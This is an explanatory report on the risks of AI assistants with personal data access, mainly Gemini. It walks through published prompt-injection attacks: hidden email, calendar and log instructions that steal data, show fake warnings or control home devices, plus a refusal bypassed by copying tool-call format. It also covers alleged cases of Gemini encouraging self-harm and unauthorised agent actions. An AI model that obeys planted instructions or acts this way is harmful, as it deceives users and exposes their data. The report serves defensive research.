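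Companies have already tried to use hidden instructions to influence the public's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to add something to the assistant's memory. Typically, a "Summarize with AI" button on a company's website opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Some prompts were designed to store whole paragraphs of advertising. All the companies were real businesses rather than criminal groups, and several gave health or financial advice.

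These links differ from the attacks on Bing Chat because the text arrives as the user's own message, like pasted text, so separating the user's request from retrieved content would not catch them. Microsoft counted attempts and did not measure how many succeeded, though it found that results varied between assistants and over time. Users of some assistants can review stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. This works only if they think to check and can spot a planted entry, which might be as bland as a preference for one company's website.

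### Evidence since 2023

The 2023 paper showed that indirect injection was possible but not how often it worked. It gave individual examples instead of success rates, and its targets, apart from Bing Chat and a programming assistant, were test applications with prepared data. The attacks on the programming assistant became much less effective inside larger programs. Later research has filled some of these gaps. Shi and colleagues measured success rates over hundreds of unseen conversations, and Nassi and colleagues attacked the Gemini products that people use.

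Some evidence also shows what prompt injections people outside research are trying. In April 2026, Google published a search of Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion web pages each month. Google looked for well-known injection phrases, had Gemini judge whether the text seemed out of place, and then had people check the results, which mattered because most of the initial matches were articles about prompt injection.

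Much of what remained was fairly mild. Some authors hid jokes, such as an instruction to change the assistant's tone, and others wanted AI summaries to include extra context or promote their business. A few tried to steal data, and some told the assistant to delete all the files on the user's computer. Google thought the deletion attempts were unlikely to work and saw little sign of the more advanced methods researchers had published. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute numbers, so this could be a rise from a very small base.

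Help Net Security reported that the security firm Forcepoint found more serious attempts in the same month. One page contained complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at assistants that can spend money. The same templates appeared on several sites, which Forcepoint took as a sign of organised tools. Google's search left out most social media, and neither company's search covered private email or calendars, which make up much of what a personal assistant reads. Both companies counted planted instructions but did not measure how many assistants followed them.

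## Harmful and false answers

A chatbot with no access to anyone's accounts can still give false medical advice or encourage a dangerous plan. Comparing the harm from an assistant's answers with the harm such a chatbot could cause helps show what the assistant's access contributes. Sometimes access adds very little, but in other cases it makes a false answer easier to plant or harder to notice.

### Errors about the user's own affairs

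A hospital letter might say that a scan showed no clear change and that the patient should return in three months. A summary that reads "your scan was clear" makes the result sound better than it was and omits the follow-up. A chatbot could make the same mistake with a pasted letter, but the patient would have the original open in front of them. An assistant with access to a mailbox finds the letter itself, so the patient may only ever see the summary. The assistant can also accurately summarise the wrong letter, such as last year's.

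Researchers have measured such errors in medical summaries, but there appear to be no comparable published rates for Gemini's answers about people's bills or email. *CARE* (2026), which proposes a safety check for medical summaries, cites two 2025 studies. One found a 1–2% rate of invented content in controlled tests of note-writing, and the other found at least one unsupported statement in 42% of summaries. The gap may be partly due to different ways of counting errors. If 1.5% of sentences contain an invention, and the errors are independent, the chance that a 30-sentence summary contains at least one is 1 − 0.985³⁰, or about 36%.

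A reader can check an invented statement against the discharge letter, but a missing instruction is harder to catch because the summary contains nothing to check. *CARE* handles omissions by showing the reader sentences from the original that seem important and are probably missing from the summary. It limits the expected share of a document's real omissions that it fails to show, while keeping down the amount of text the reader has to reread, since too much rereading would use up the time the summary saved. It is intended for clinicians, who know what a discharge letter should contain, unlike most patients.

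*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) found that the summaries were highly accurate and posed minimal safety risk, though their completeness varied more. Most failures were subtle distortions or over-interpretations rather than inventions. Telling a patient "your scan was clear" when the report is less certain would be an error of this kind. Such errors are probably the hardest for patients to catch, because nothing in the summary looks out of place.

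### When personal data prevents errors

Access to personal data can also make answers safer. Someone who takes a blood thinner might ask which painkiller to buy for a sore back. A chatbot without access to their prescriptions may suggest ibuprofen, which is fine for most people but raises this person's risk of bleeding. An assistant with access could warn them. Similarly, a chatbot without access to the household's data could have listed common causes of a $389 electricity bill, but it couldn't have matched the household's hourly usage to its rate plan.

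The evidence for this argument is indirect. The cancer study suggests that a model can restate one person's medical information with few factual errors. More complex input and longer summaries were also associated with greater completeness and helpfulness, but not with greater faithfulness to the source. Giving a model more of someone's records may therefore help it leave out less without making its statements more accurate. These are correlations, however, and the study did not compare answers to the same questions with and without a patient's records, which would test the argument directly.

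An assistant with access to a user's records will probably make fewer errors from missing information but more from misreading it. This is likely an improvement for the painkiller question, since an assistant that misreads one prescription in fifty may still be safer than a chatbot that never sees any. For a general question, such as how a heat pump works, the records add little useful information and give the assistant more text to misread.

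### False warnings in the assistant's own voice

Outsiders can also cause false answers on purpose by planting text in what the assistant reads. The security firm HiddenLayer gave an early demonstration in Google's products. In *New Gemini for Workspace Vulnerability Enabling Phishing & Content Manipulation*, Martin and Yeung (2024) describe sending themselves an email with instructions, in white text, for answering a question about a trip to Cancún. Instead of describing the trip, Gemini warned that the user's password had been compromised and gave the address of a fake Google page for changing it.

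Martin and Yeung then tried other Google apps. In Slides, they put instructions in a presentation's speaker notes, and Gemini produced a poem instead of a summary as soon as they opened its side panel, before they had asked for anything. In Drive, instructions in one document changed Gemini's summary of another. Planted instructions also worked in a file shared by another account. Google marked their report "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", and SecurityWeek's *Security Firm Shows How Threat Actors Could Abuse Google's Gemini AI Assistant* reported that Google planned no fixes.

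*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a more convincing version that existed by July 2025, in which an ordinary-looking email contained hidden instructions. When the user clicked "Summarize this email", Gemini summarised it, then added a false warning that the user's Gmail password had been compromised, with a phone number to call. The email needed no links or attachments, so a spam filter had less to catch. Figueroa wrote that the technique still worked despite the defences Google had added since 2024, but rated the risk as moderate because the user still had to act on the warning.

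Google's public response had changed by then. *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* (Kovacs) quotes a spokesperson who described prompt injection as a continued priority and said the company had deployed "numerous strong defenses". Google also said it had seen no evidence of attackers using this method. In January 2026 it fixed a related flaw. *The Google Calendar Setting That Could Put You at Risk* (Captain, 2026) reports that a malicious calendar invitation could make Gemini recommend a scam website or give out a fake meeting link. *AI Email Summaries Create a New Phishing Attack Surface* (Underhill, 2026) reports similar false alerts in Microsoft Copilot's email summaries.

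When an assistant is built into the mailbox, the warning can appear without the user pasting in the email. The warning is also more believable, because a notice about a Gmail password looks far more official in Gmail's own side panel than in a stranger's email. How many people are exposed depends partly on default settings. Engadget's *Gemini could be poking through your emails* reported that many of Gmail's free Gemini features, including email summaries, are on by default. This raises *q*, the chance that the assistant reads the planted text, in the earlier estimate of an attack's victims, *nqp*.

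Planted text can make an assistant report false but plausible invoice details, which a reader has much less reason to question than a sudden warning about a password. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* (Gibney) describes a laboratory test at the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email changed the details of an invoice. The model received 1,009 characters, of which the recipient could see only 537. All ten summaries of the email gave a false date and a total of €46,200, more than five times the real amount, and none mentioned that the visible text gave different details.

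The test shows what the attack can do to an undefended system, but its perfect score can't be used to estimate how often Gemini would fail. Gibney deliberately built the summariser without safeguards and used Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Gemini. He also set the model to vary its output as little as possible, so ten runs on one email are closer to one observation than to ten.

### Persuasion without personal data

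An AI model can be very persuasive without knowing anything about the person it is talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of AI models and several groups of people in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic.

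| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control chat (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching helped the debaters only slightly, if at all. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. Its lead disappeared when the researchers limited its messages to about 50 words and delayed them by about 90 seconds, close to the debaters' own pace. Without those limits, it wrote almost 300 words at a time, almost instantly.

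Hackenburg and colleagues attribute much of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it made. The limits reduced that number from about 37 per conversation to about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false. A model that argues from false claims may therefore persuade people about as well as one that gets its facts right.

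The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When the researchers followed up with participants in September 2026, they could no longer detect either effect on donations. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

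The experiments did not test an assistant that knows the user. The persuaders and participants were strangers, and the researchers describe no condition in which the AI could read someone's messages or use memories of earlier chats. One possible explanation they give for the results is that making many claims may work because it raises the chance that a person hears the one argument they find convincing. An assistant with access to the person's data might find that argument sooner.

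Some evidence suggests that tailoring arguments to a person does not make them much more persuasive. Conversations in which human persuaders relied mainly on stories, the other person's values or open questions were no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. However, a persuader can learn little about a stranger's values in a 14-minute conversation, so this is weak evidence about an assistant with access to years of a user's email.

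Repetition may matter more than tailoring, since someone may talk to an assistant every day. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would maintain the persuasive effect or increase it. They also instructed their models to persuade. The maker of an ordinary assistant may have no reason to do this, but outsiders may try to, like the 31 companies that tried to plant recommendations in assistants' memories.

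### Dependence and the Gemini lawsuits

Memory can also make a conversation feel more like a relationship. In Google's *Thinking through the ethics of AI assistants with Iason Gabriel* (2025), Gabriel, who works on ethics at Google DeepMind, predicted that people would tell AI things they had never expected to tell a computer. He also cited evidence that AI companions improve some people's wellbeing and help them prepare for conversations with others. He called for safeguards, including some kind of check-in, with pushback when needed.

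A lawsuit filed in March 2026 alleges that such safeguards failed. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in October 2025, about two months after he began using Gemini. CBS News' *Google faces first lawsuit alleging its AI chatbot encouraged a Florida man* describes his family's complaint. The complaint alleges that Gavalas first used Gemini for help with writing, shopping and travel, and that their exchanges became a romance in which Gemini played his wife. Gemini then allegedly sent him on real-world "missions", claimed that federal agents were after him, and directed him to kill himself.

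The complaint partly blames features that made Gemini seem more personal. It alleges that persistent memory and Gemini Live, the voice mode, deepened the man's attachment, according to Tech Times' *Google's Gemini AI Sued After Family Claims Chatbot Pushed Man Toward Suicide* (2026). The Decoder's *Google faces wrongful death suit* reported that Gemini could also detect and respond to emotion in his voice, and that his father found 2,000 pages of chat logs.

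Google's *Our statement on the Gavalas lawsuit* responds that Gemini is designed not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm. Google says Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred Gavalas to a crisis hotline many times, but concedes that AI models are not perfect. Both accounts could be true, since a system can give out a hotline number and still continue a harmful story. In April 2026, AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC* listed the case as at an early stage and reported that Google had not yet answered in court.

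None of these accounts describes Gemini using Gavalas's email or files, and a chatbot without access to them could have produced the alleged conversations. The memory feature could have let the story resume in a new chat. But a story can also continue within one very long chat, so the court may find it hard to separate the effect of the memory feature from that of the conversation.

A second lawsuit involves even less access. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the plaintiff's lawyers, describes a 13-year-old who began using AI Mode, a Gemini-powered feature of Google Search, on a school laptop. They allege that she was exchanging thousands of messages a month by March 2026, and that Gemini diagnosed her with severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and coached her to hide her distress. Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* reports that she did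 not attempt suicide. It also includes a Google spokesperson's reply that the company has built the protections it uses in ordinary search, such as showing hotline information, into its AI search features.

The allegations in both lawsuits are unproven. If they are true, frequent conversation can be enough to cause serious harm, even without access to personal data. Memory might even help prevent such harm, because a system that stores several weeks of messages could detect a decline that no single conversation would reveal. It would then have to respond to that decline instead of continuing the story.

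### Material about people the user knows

False answers can also harm people who aren't using the AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him* (2026) describes Starbuck's allegation that Google's AI invented accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google does not contend that the statements are true. In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the case to continue, but at this stage Delaware's courts consider only whether the alleged facts are conceivable. According to the complaint, 2,843,917 people saw the statements, but that figure came from Google's AI, and Google argues that it is unreliable.

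Google's AI would not have needed access to anyone's files to make these statements. Starbuck is a public figure, so a model can associate his name with material from the web. A model has little or no information about most private people until it can read a user's messages and photos. Suppose a man asks his assistant what his sister thinks about selling their parents' house. The assistant mistakes a cousin's message for hers and replies that she has agreed. Only one person reads the false statement, but his opinion matters to her. He may also believe it readily, because the rest of the answer correctly describes the family.

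Access to a photo library makes it easier to alter photos of real people, because the assistant can find the pictures itself, though a chatbot that accepts uploads can already make such images. A larger set of photos might also allow a better likeness. The user can give the assistant permission to open the library, but the friends and relatives in the pictures have not agreed to new images of themselves. There appear to be no documented cases of harm from material that Gemini made out of a user's own photos or messages, so this part of the risk is inferred.

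Google's output guidelines would rule out some of this material, including sexually explicit images and malicious attacks on a person. Their rule on factual errors does not mention harm to reputation. A realistic picture of a colleague drunk at a party they never attended, made as a joke, may therefore break none of the listed rules, even if other colleagues mistake it for a real photo.

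## Disclosure of the user's data

An outsider can steal a user's private information by planting instructions in what the assistant reads. The assistant can also tell someone too much without being attacked. Information that doesn't look secret can still be valuable. For example, an attacker who receives a user's password-reset emails may be able to take over the associated accounts.

### The three conditions for theft

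Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three features that together let an attacker steal data through an assistant. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists them as:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Each condition corresponds to a part of Shi and colleagues' model of an attack. Without private data, `d_priv` is empty and there is nothing to steal. Without untrusted content, there is no `x_adv`, so the attacker cannot influence the assistant. Without a way to send data out, the output `y` may contain the user's passport number but never reaches the attacker. Removing any one condition therefore stops this kind of theft, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

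Even when an assistant meets all three conditions, an attacker can steal data only if the model follows the attacker's text. Willison writes that an attacker can "easily" trick such an assistant. This is consistent with Shi and colleagues' tests of Gemini 2.0 without defences, but how easily an attacker can trick a defended product depends on its defences. The assistant can also meet the conditions across separate conversations. For example, it might save an attacker's instruction to memory in one conversation and first see the private data in another, days later.

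A single tool can meet all three conditions. For example, an assistant that can read and send email meets them because a mailbox contains private data and accepts text from strangers. Willison also describes a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store code. The connector let an assistant read private projects and public problem reports, which anyone can write. It could also propose code changes in a way that exposed the private material.

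Some of these conditions are harder to remove than others. In the electricity bill example, Gemini needed the household's data to explain the charge, and the bills themselves were untrusted content. According to Willison, companies have usually fixed these flaws by blocking the routes by which data can leave. This keeps the assistant useful, but the company must find every route. It also does little for people who combine tools from different makers, since no single company controls the combination.

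### An assistant that can only create calendar events

Suppose an assistant can read the user's calendar and create events in it, but cannot send email, open web pages or show links. The calendar may contain private data, such as a doctor's appointment or a meeting about redundancies. The assistant also reads untrusted content, because other people can send the user invitations. It has no obvious way to send data out.

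Other people may be able to see the calendar events an assistant creates. If colleagues can open the user's calendar, an attacker among them can read whatever the assistant writes in an event's description. If the assistant can add guests, the invitation may send the description to an outside address. The Hacker News quotes the security firm Praetorian making the same point about any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to.

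The theft fails if the assistant can create only private events with no guests. An attacker could still fill the calendar with false meetings, but would not learn anything from them. The theft also fails if the assistant ignores all text from other people, although it would then know very little about the meetings they organise. Removing the assistant's ability to read the calendar protects existing appointments, but not private details the user mentions in the conversation, such as a request to book an hour with an oncologist.

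### The Gemini calendar case

The security firm Miggo demonstrated such a theft against Gemini in research published in January 2026. The attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in the event's description. The instructions had no effect until the target asked Gemini about their schedule. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) gives "Am I free on Saturday?" as an example of a question that could trigger them.

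To answer the user's question, Gemini read the calendar, including the event description containing the attacker's instructions. It followed them by summarising the user's meetings for a particular day, including private ones, creating a new event and writing the summary in that event's description. It then gave the user a harmless reply, such as that the time was free. The user's question required only reading the calendar, and the user had no reason to look for a new event.

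Shi and colleagues had tested a similar attack, in which the assistant wrote private data into an event that the attacker had shared. In Miggo's version, Gemini created the event itself, so the attacker also needed permission to see it. SecurityWeek's *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini* says that the event was accessible to the attacker, but Miggo's own statement, as quoted by The Hacker News, says only that it was visible in "many enterprise calendar configurations". The attack was therefore probably more dangerous in workplaces where people can see each other's calendars than for someone with a private calendar.

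The instructions were hard to recognise as malicious because users often ask assistants to summarise meetings and create events. According to Miggo, the attack worked despite changes Google had made after an earlier attack through calendar invitations. Google confirmed and fixed the new flaw. The published accounts describe a demonstration by researchers and mention no real victims.

### Tenable's three Gemini flaws

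*The Trifecta* (2025), by the security firm Tenable, describes three further flaws in Gemini products. Tenable reported them to Google between December 2024 and April 2025. The title refers to the number of flaws rather than to Willison's three conditions, and not every flaw meets those conditions by itself.

| Product | Private data | Way in | Way out | Google's fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Assist, which explains the logs of programs running on Google Cloud | Details of the customer's cloud systems | Text that a visitor's software sends to a public website, which the log records | A link in the log summary, if the user clicks it | Log summaries no longer show working links |
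| Search Personalization, which adapts answers to the user's search history | Saved information and location | Searches that a malicious page adds to the history | A link in Gemini's answer, if the user clicks it | Google withdrew the vulnerable model |
| Browsing Tool, which opens web pages for Gemini | Saved information and location | None of its own, so the attacker needs a separate injection | The web address that Gemini opens | Google blocked this way out for indirect injections |

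In Tenable's demonstration of the Cloud Assist flaw, instructions in a log entry made Gemini show a phishing link in its summary, and the attacker used the link to obtain the mock victim's login details. This is a content harm because the link worked by deceiving the person who read the summary. Tenable did not demonstrate a theft of cloud data, but its researchers argued that an attacker could have Gemini look up weaknesses in the customer's cloud systems and put the results in a link. This seems plausible because Gemini had permission to look up such information, but it is weaker evidence than a demonstrated theft would be. The attacker would not have needed an account and could have sent the same text to many public websites at once.

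The attack on Search Personalization required more of the user, who first had to visit a malicious page. The page made the user's browser start several Google searches and stopped each one after Google had recorded it. Gemini did not process very long searches, so the researchers split the instructions across several short ones. When the user later talked to Gemini, it treated the recorded searches as instructions and produced a link that contained the user's saved information. Clicking the link would have sent that information to the attacker.

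Gemini's Browsing Tool could send out the user's data without a click. To open a web page, a browser sends the page's address to a server, and that address can contain extra text. If the text includes the user's name and location, the server's owner receives them, even though the assistant appears only to be reading a page. Gemini refused a plain request to send saved information this way because the request looked suspicious. When the researchers copied the format of Gemini's internal tool calls, which they had seen in its displayed reasoning, Gemini complied and sent the test user's data to their server. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that Gemini did not ask for confirmation first.

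Google took two to four months to fix the flaws after Tenable reported them. It fixed the Cloud Assist flaw in 76 days, according to the dates in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), and the Browsing Tool flaw in 63. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025) shows that Google was still working on the search personalization flaw after 97 days and described its fix after 112. Users remained exposed during these periods and for an unknown time before Tenable found the flaws.

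OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerabilities Exposed Users to Data Theft Risks* (2025) reports no data theft from the three Gemini flaws. The OECD still classifies them as an "AI incident" rather than a potential hazard because they exposed users to harm. Counts of AI incidents can therefore include cases with no reported data theft.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak was a similar flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an employee's email and files. It also let data leave through a web address. The firm Aim Security found it in January 2025, and Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak*.

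The attacker first sent an employee an email that read like ordinary business correspondence. Its instructions were worded as if for the employee, not an AI, which helped them get past Microsoft's injection detector. Copilot read the email only when the employee asked about a subject it covered. SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* gives staff onboarding and leave of absence as examples. An attacker could raise *q*, the chance that the assistant reads the text, by mentioning several common subjects.

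Copilot then followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it in the address of an image in its answer. The app automatically tried to load the image, which sent the address through a Microsoft service to the attacker's server. A reviewer who looked only at Copilot's tools might have missed this route, because Copilot could not send email. The employee saw, at most, what looked like a broken image. The attacker had also told Copilot not to mention the email, so the answer did not show where the instructions came from.

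Security researchers call this a "zero-click" attack because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything. The victim still has to ask Copilot something that makes it retrieve the email.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to steal data from an AI system in general use. Whether it was the first depends on which earlier attacks count. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extension of attacks already seen in a dozen products, which sent out stolen data through a link that the user clicked. EchoLeak also remained a demonstration by researchers. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it in June, saying it had no evidence of real attacks.

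The lack of known victims is reassuring but not conclusive, because few victims would have had anything to report. In the calendar attack the user got a correct answer, and in EchoLeak the user might have seen only a missing picture. Companies can search their own records for attacks, but outsiders cannot check how thoroughly they did so.

### Disclosure without an attacker

An assistant can also disclose private information when everyone involved is honest. Suppose a user asks an assistant to book physiotherapy, and the clinic needs the user's name and the doctor's referral. The assistant finds both in an email, along with the user's full insurance details, and sends everything. The clinic is the right recipient and the user asked for the message, but the assistant has disclosed insurance details that the clinic didn't need.

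The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why this is wrong. Under the theory, privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits the context, so the same information can be private in one place and proper to share in another. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) sets out the theory's five elements of a flow, all of which must fit the norms of the context for the flow to respect privacy. The table shows how changing any one element could make the message to the clinic improper.

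| Element | A proper flow | A change that would make it improper |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The patient, through the assistant | A colleague who came across the referral in a shared folder |
| Recipient | The physiotherapy clinic | The patient's employer |
| Subject | The patient | The patient's sister, whose medical letter is in the same mailbox |
| Type of information | The doctor's referral | The full insurance details |
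| Terms | Use only for arranging treatment | Use for advertising as well |

*Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar medical example and explains why limiting the assistant's access does not fully solve the problem. The necessary and unnecessary details are often in the same document, and ordinary search returns whatever is relevant, regardless of who will receive it. The user also cannot easily decide everything in advance, because an assistant chooses what to look up as it works.

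When an assistant uses another company's service, that company receives whatever the assistant includes in the tool call, and any extra information may never appear on the user's screen. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), a paper on such disclosures, argues that permission to read information is not permission to pass it to another company. In its example, a postal address is appropriate for arranging a delivery but not for a product-support request. A user who sees only the answer to their support question would not know that the company had also received their address.

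An assistant's memory can carry information from one context into another. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) examines this problem for disabled people who use AI assistants. A user might, for instance, mention a disability while asking for help with travel, and later ask the same assistant to write to a prospective employer. If the assistant mentions the disability in that message, it discloses accurate information that the user shared for a different purpose.

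The user's data can also include information about other people, and the user's permission does not necessarily settle whether the assistant should share it. For example, a mailbox may contain a friend's account of a divorce. If the user asks the assistant to explain to their book club why the friend has stopped coming, the assistant can find the reason in the mailbox, but the friend may not want the club to know. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests models on information that concerns several people, which earlier tests did not separate from information about one person.

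### Testing whether models share appropriately

The best-known measurement comes from ConfAIde, a 2024 test cited in *Loyal Agents* (2026) that used questions and tasks to assess models' privacy judgements. GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time, which shows that a capable model could often fail to keep a secret without anyone hacking it. The result is weak evidence of how often a current assistant would do so, because models have changed and because a test of secrets contains far more of them than ordinary correspondence does.

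Even a much lower rate could matter for an assistant that sends many messages. A hypothetical assistant that sent five messages a week and included something inappropriate in 2% of them would make about five improper disclosures a year. Most would probably be minor, but the user can't easily take back an email and may not notice the mistake.

*A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity* (2026) tests disclosure in conversations where one language model tries to obtain private information that another holds. The scenarios vary in whether the context calls for the information and whether the person asking has a legitimate role in receiving it. The table applies the experiment's four types of scenario to a patient's test results.

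| Does the context call for the information? | Does the asker have a suitable role? | Example | Share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | A shop assistant asks during a delivery | No |
| No | Only in another context | The patient's doctor asks while organising a school fair | No |
| Yes | No | Another patient asks in a clinic's support group | No |
| Yes | Yes | The doctor asks before an appointment | Yes |

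The school fair example shows why a list of approved recipients is not enough, since the doctor is entitled to the results but not for that purpose. An assistant that checked only the recipient's name would share them, and one that checked only whether the conversation was friendly might too. The experiment involves no intercepted messages or compromised tools, so it tests only the model's judgement about an open request.

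Training can improve that judgement. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* instructs models to reason about what is appropriate before disclosing information, then rewards them in training for following the norms. *Loyal Agents* reports that this substantially reduced inappropriate disclosure while the models still did their tasks. Instructions alone seem less dependable. PrivacyLens, a 2024 test of agents carrying out tasks for a user, found substantial leakage even when the prompt included an instruction to protect privacy.

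All such tests require someone to decide what is appropriate. Some researchers take the norms from legislation, and others ask the public. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* cites a survey of 300 ChatGPT users, who judged imagined disclosures. Safeguards such as removing names affected their judgements more than the recipient's trustworthiness did. An assistant that checks only whether the recipient is trustworthy could therefore miss what many users care about. The survey also can't establish what a particular family or workplace expects.

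The theory is less helpful when the recipient has a legitimate role but opposing interests. When an assistant negotiates the price of a used car for a buyer, the seller may reasonably ask about the buyer's budget, but the buyer will probably pay more if the assistant reveals the most they can afford. The seller may learn this amount just by asking, without planting hidden instructions. *Loyal Agents* studies opponents who probe for such information, and argues that neither contextual norms nor fixed privacy filters cover this threat.

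### What Google keeps and reviews

Google also receives the user's data when it runs Gemini. This differs from a leak because Google is a known recipient and describes its use of the data in its terms. Users may still dislike those terms or not know about them, and people who appear in a user's email have not agreed to them.

Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (May 2026) for personal accounts, Google deletes saved chats after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. Human reviewers read some chats to improve Google's services and to check for harm or abuse. Google separates chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers. It keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

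If a user turns off the Keep Activity setting, Google keeps new chats for 72 hours and does not use them to train its models unless the user sends feedback. Feedback can include the last 24 hours of chats and data from connected apps. Even with the setting off, Google may have people review chats to protect users, the public or itself. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

The notice advises people not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. This advice is easy to follow with a chatbot that sees only what the user types. If the assistant is connected to a mailbox, however, a question about last week's messages can lead it to retrieve a confidential email that the user has forgotten.

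Under separate terms for work accounts, Google lets an organisation's administrators decide how long to keep conversations, including indefinitely. Google updated the notice for personal accounts again on 26 October 2026, so the current version may give different retention periods.

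## Actions the user did not authorise

An unauthorised action is one the user did not ask for or would not have approved. It can be a step in stealing data, as in Miggo's calendar attack. It can also do harm without exposing any data, as when an assistant deletes an appointment or turns on the boiler in an empty flat.

An assistant may take actions the user did not authorise because it follows an outsider's hidden instructions or because it misreads the request or its surroundings. Díaz and colleagues point out that in both cases the potential damage grows with the assistant's permissions. An assistant that misunderstands a request might cause a missed meeting if it controls only a calendar, but it could cost the user a lot of money if it can make payments.

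### Attacks through calendar invitations

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) attacked the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and the Gemini-based version of Google Assistant. They put instructions in the titles of calendar invitations, the subjects of emails and the names of shared files. An attacker needs to know the target's email address and get an invitation onto the target's calendar. Some people's settings block invitations from strangers, but Nassi and colleagues argue that most users probably never change the default, and that some likely attackers, such as a spouse or a former friend, are already known senders.

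The planted instructions took effect when the user asked Gemini an ordinary question, such as what events they had that week. Attacks on other apps and on home devices needed one more step, because Google had designed Gemini so that its calendar component could not start the one that controls the home. The instructions therefore told Gemini to wait until the user next typed something like "thanks", and then to act. When the user did so, Gemini opened a window in the home, which the user had not asked it to do.

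The study sorts its 14 scenarios into five classes. Short-term context poisoning changes what Gemini tells the user in one conversation, and long-term memory poisoning saves the attacker's text for later ones. In tool misuse, the component that read the planted text also carries out the attack, as when the calendar component deletes an event. Automatic agent invocation activates another of Gemini's components, such as the one for Google Home. Automatic app invocation makes Gemini open a separate app on an Android phone, and that app then acts with its own permissions.

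| Threat class | Result | Risk | Risk with the proposed defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Gemini reads out abusive text | High | Low |
| | Gemini promotes a fundraising project | Medium | Very low |
| | Gemini shows a link to a fraudulent site | Very high | Medium |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gemini repeats false information from its memory | Low | Very low |
| Tool misuse | Gemini deletes or adds calendar events | Medium | Very low |
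| Automatic agent invocation | Gemini opens a window in the user's home | Critical | Medium |
| | Gemini turns on the boiler | High | Low |
| | Gemini turns the lights on or off | High | Low |
| Automatic app invocation | The phone downloads a file | Medium | Very low |
| | The phone reveals its rough location | High | Low |
| | Zoom streams live video of the user | Critical | Medium |
| | The browser sends out meeting titles | Very high | Medium |
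| | The browser sends out email subjects | Critical | Medium |
| | A worm steals data and emails itself to the user's contacts | Critical | Medium |

Nassi and colleagues describe all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, but the evidence for some is indirect. For false information in memory, they rely on another researcher's earlier demonstration. They present phishing as a variation on the fundraising attack, and the worm as something an attacker could build from the email theft. The evidence for the physical effects is stronger, because they describe separate experiments with the window, the boiler and the lights, and they published videos. In the Zoom attack, Gemini opened the app and joined the attacker's meeting, which showed the attacker live video of the user.

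### How the study scores risk

The scoring method comes from a standard for assessing the cybersecurity of cars. Nassi and colleagues rate each attack's impact in four areas (financial, operational, safety and privacy) on a scale from negligible to critical. A financial loss of under $100 is minor, for example, and one of over $10,000 is critical. The highest of the four ratings becomes the overall impact:

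`impact = max(financial, operational, safety, privacy)`

Likelihood is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where 3 is the easiest for the attacker:

`likelihood = (equipment + expertise + opportunity + knowledge + time + interaction) / 6`

A matrix then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating.
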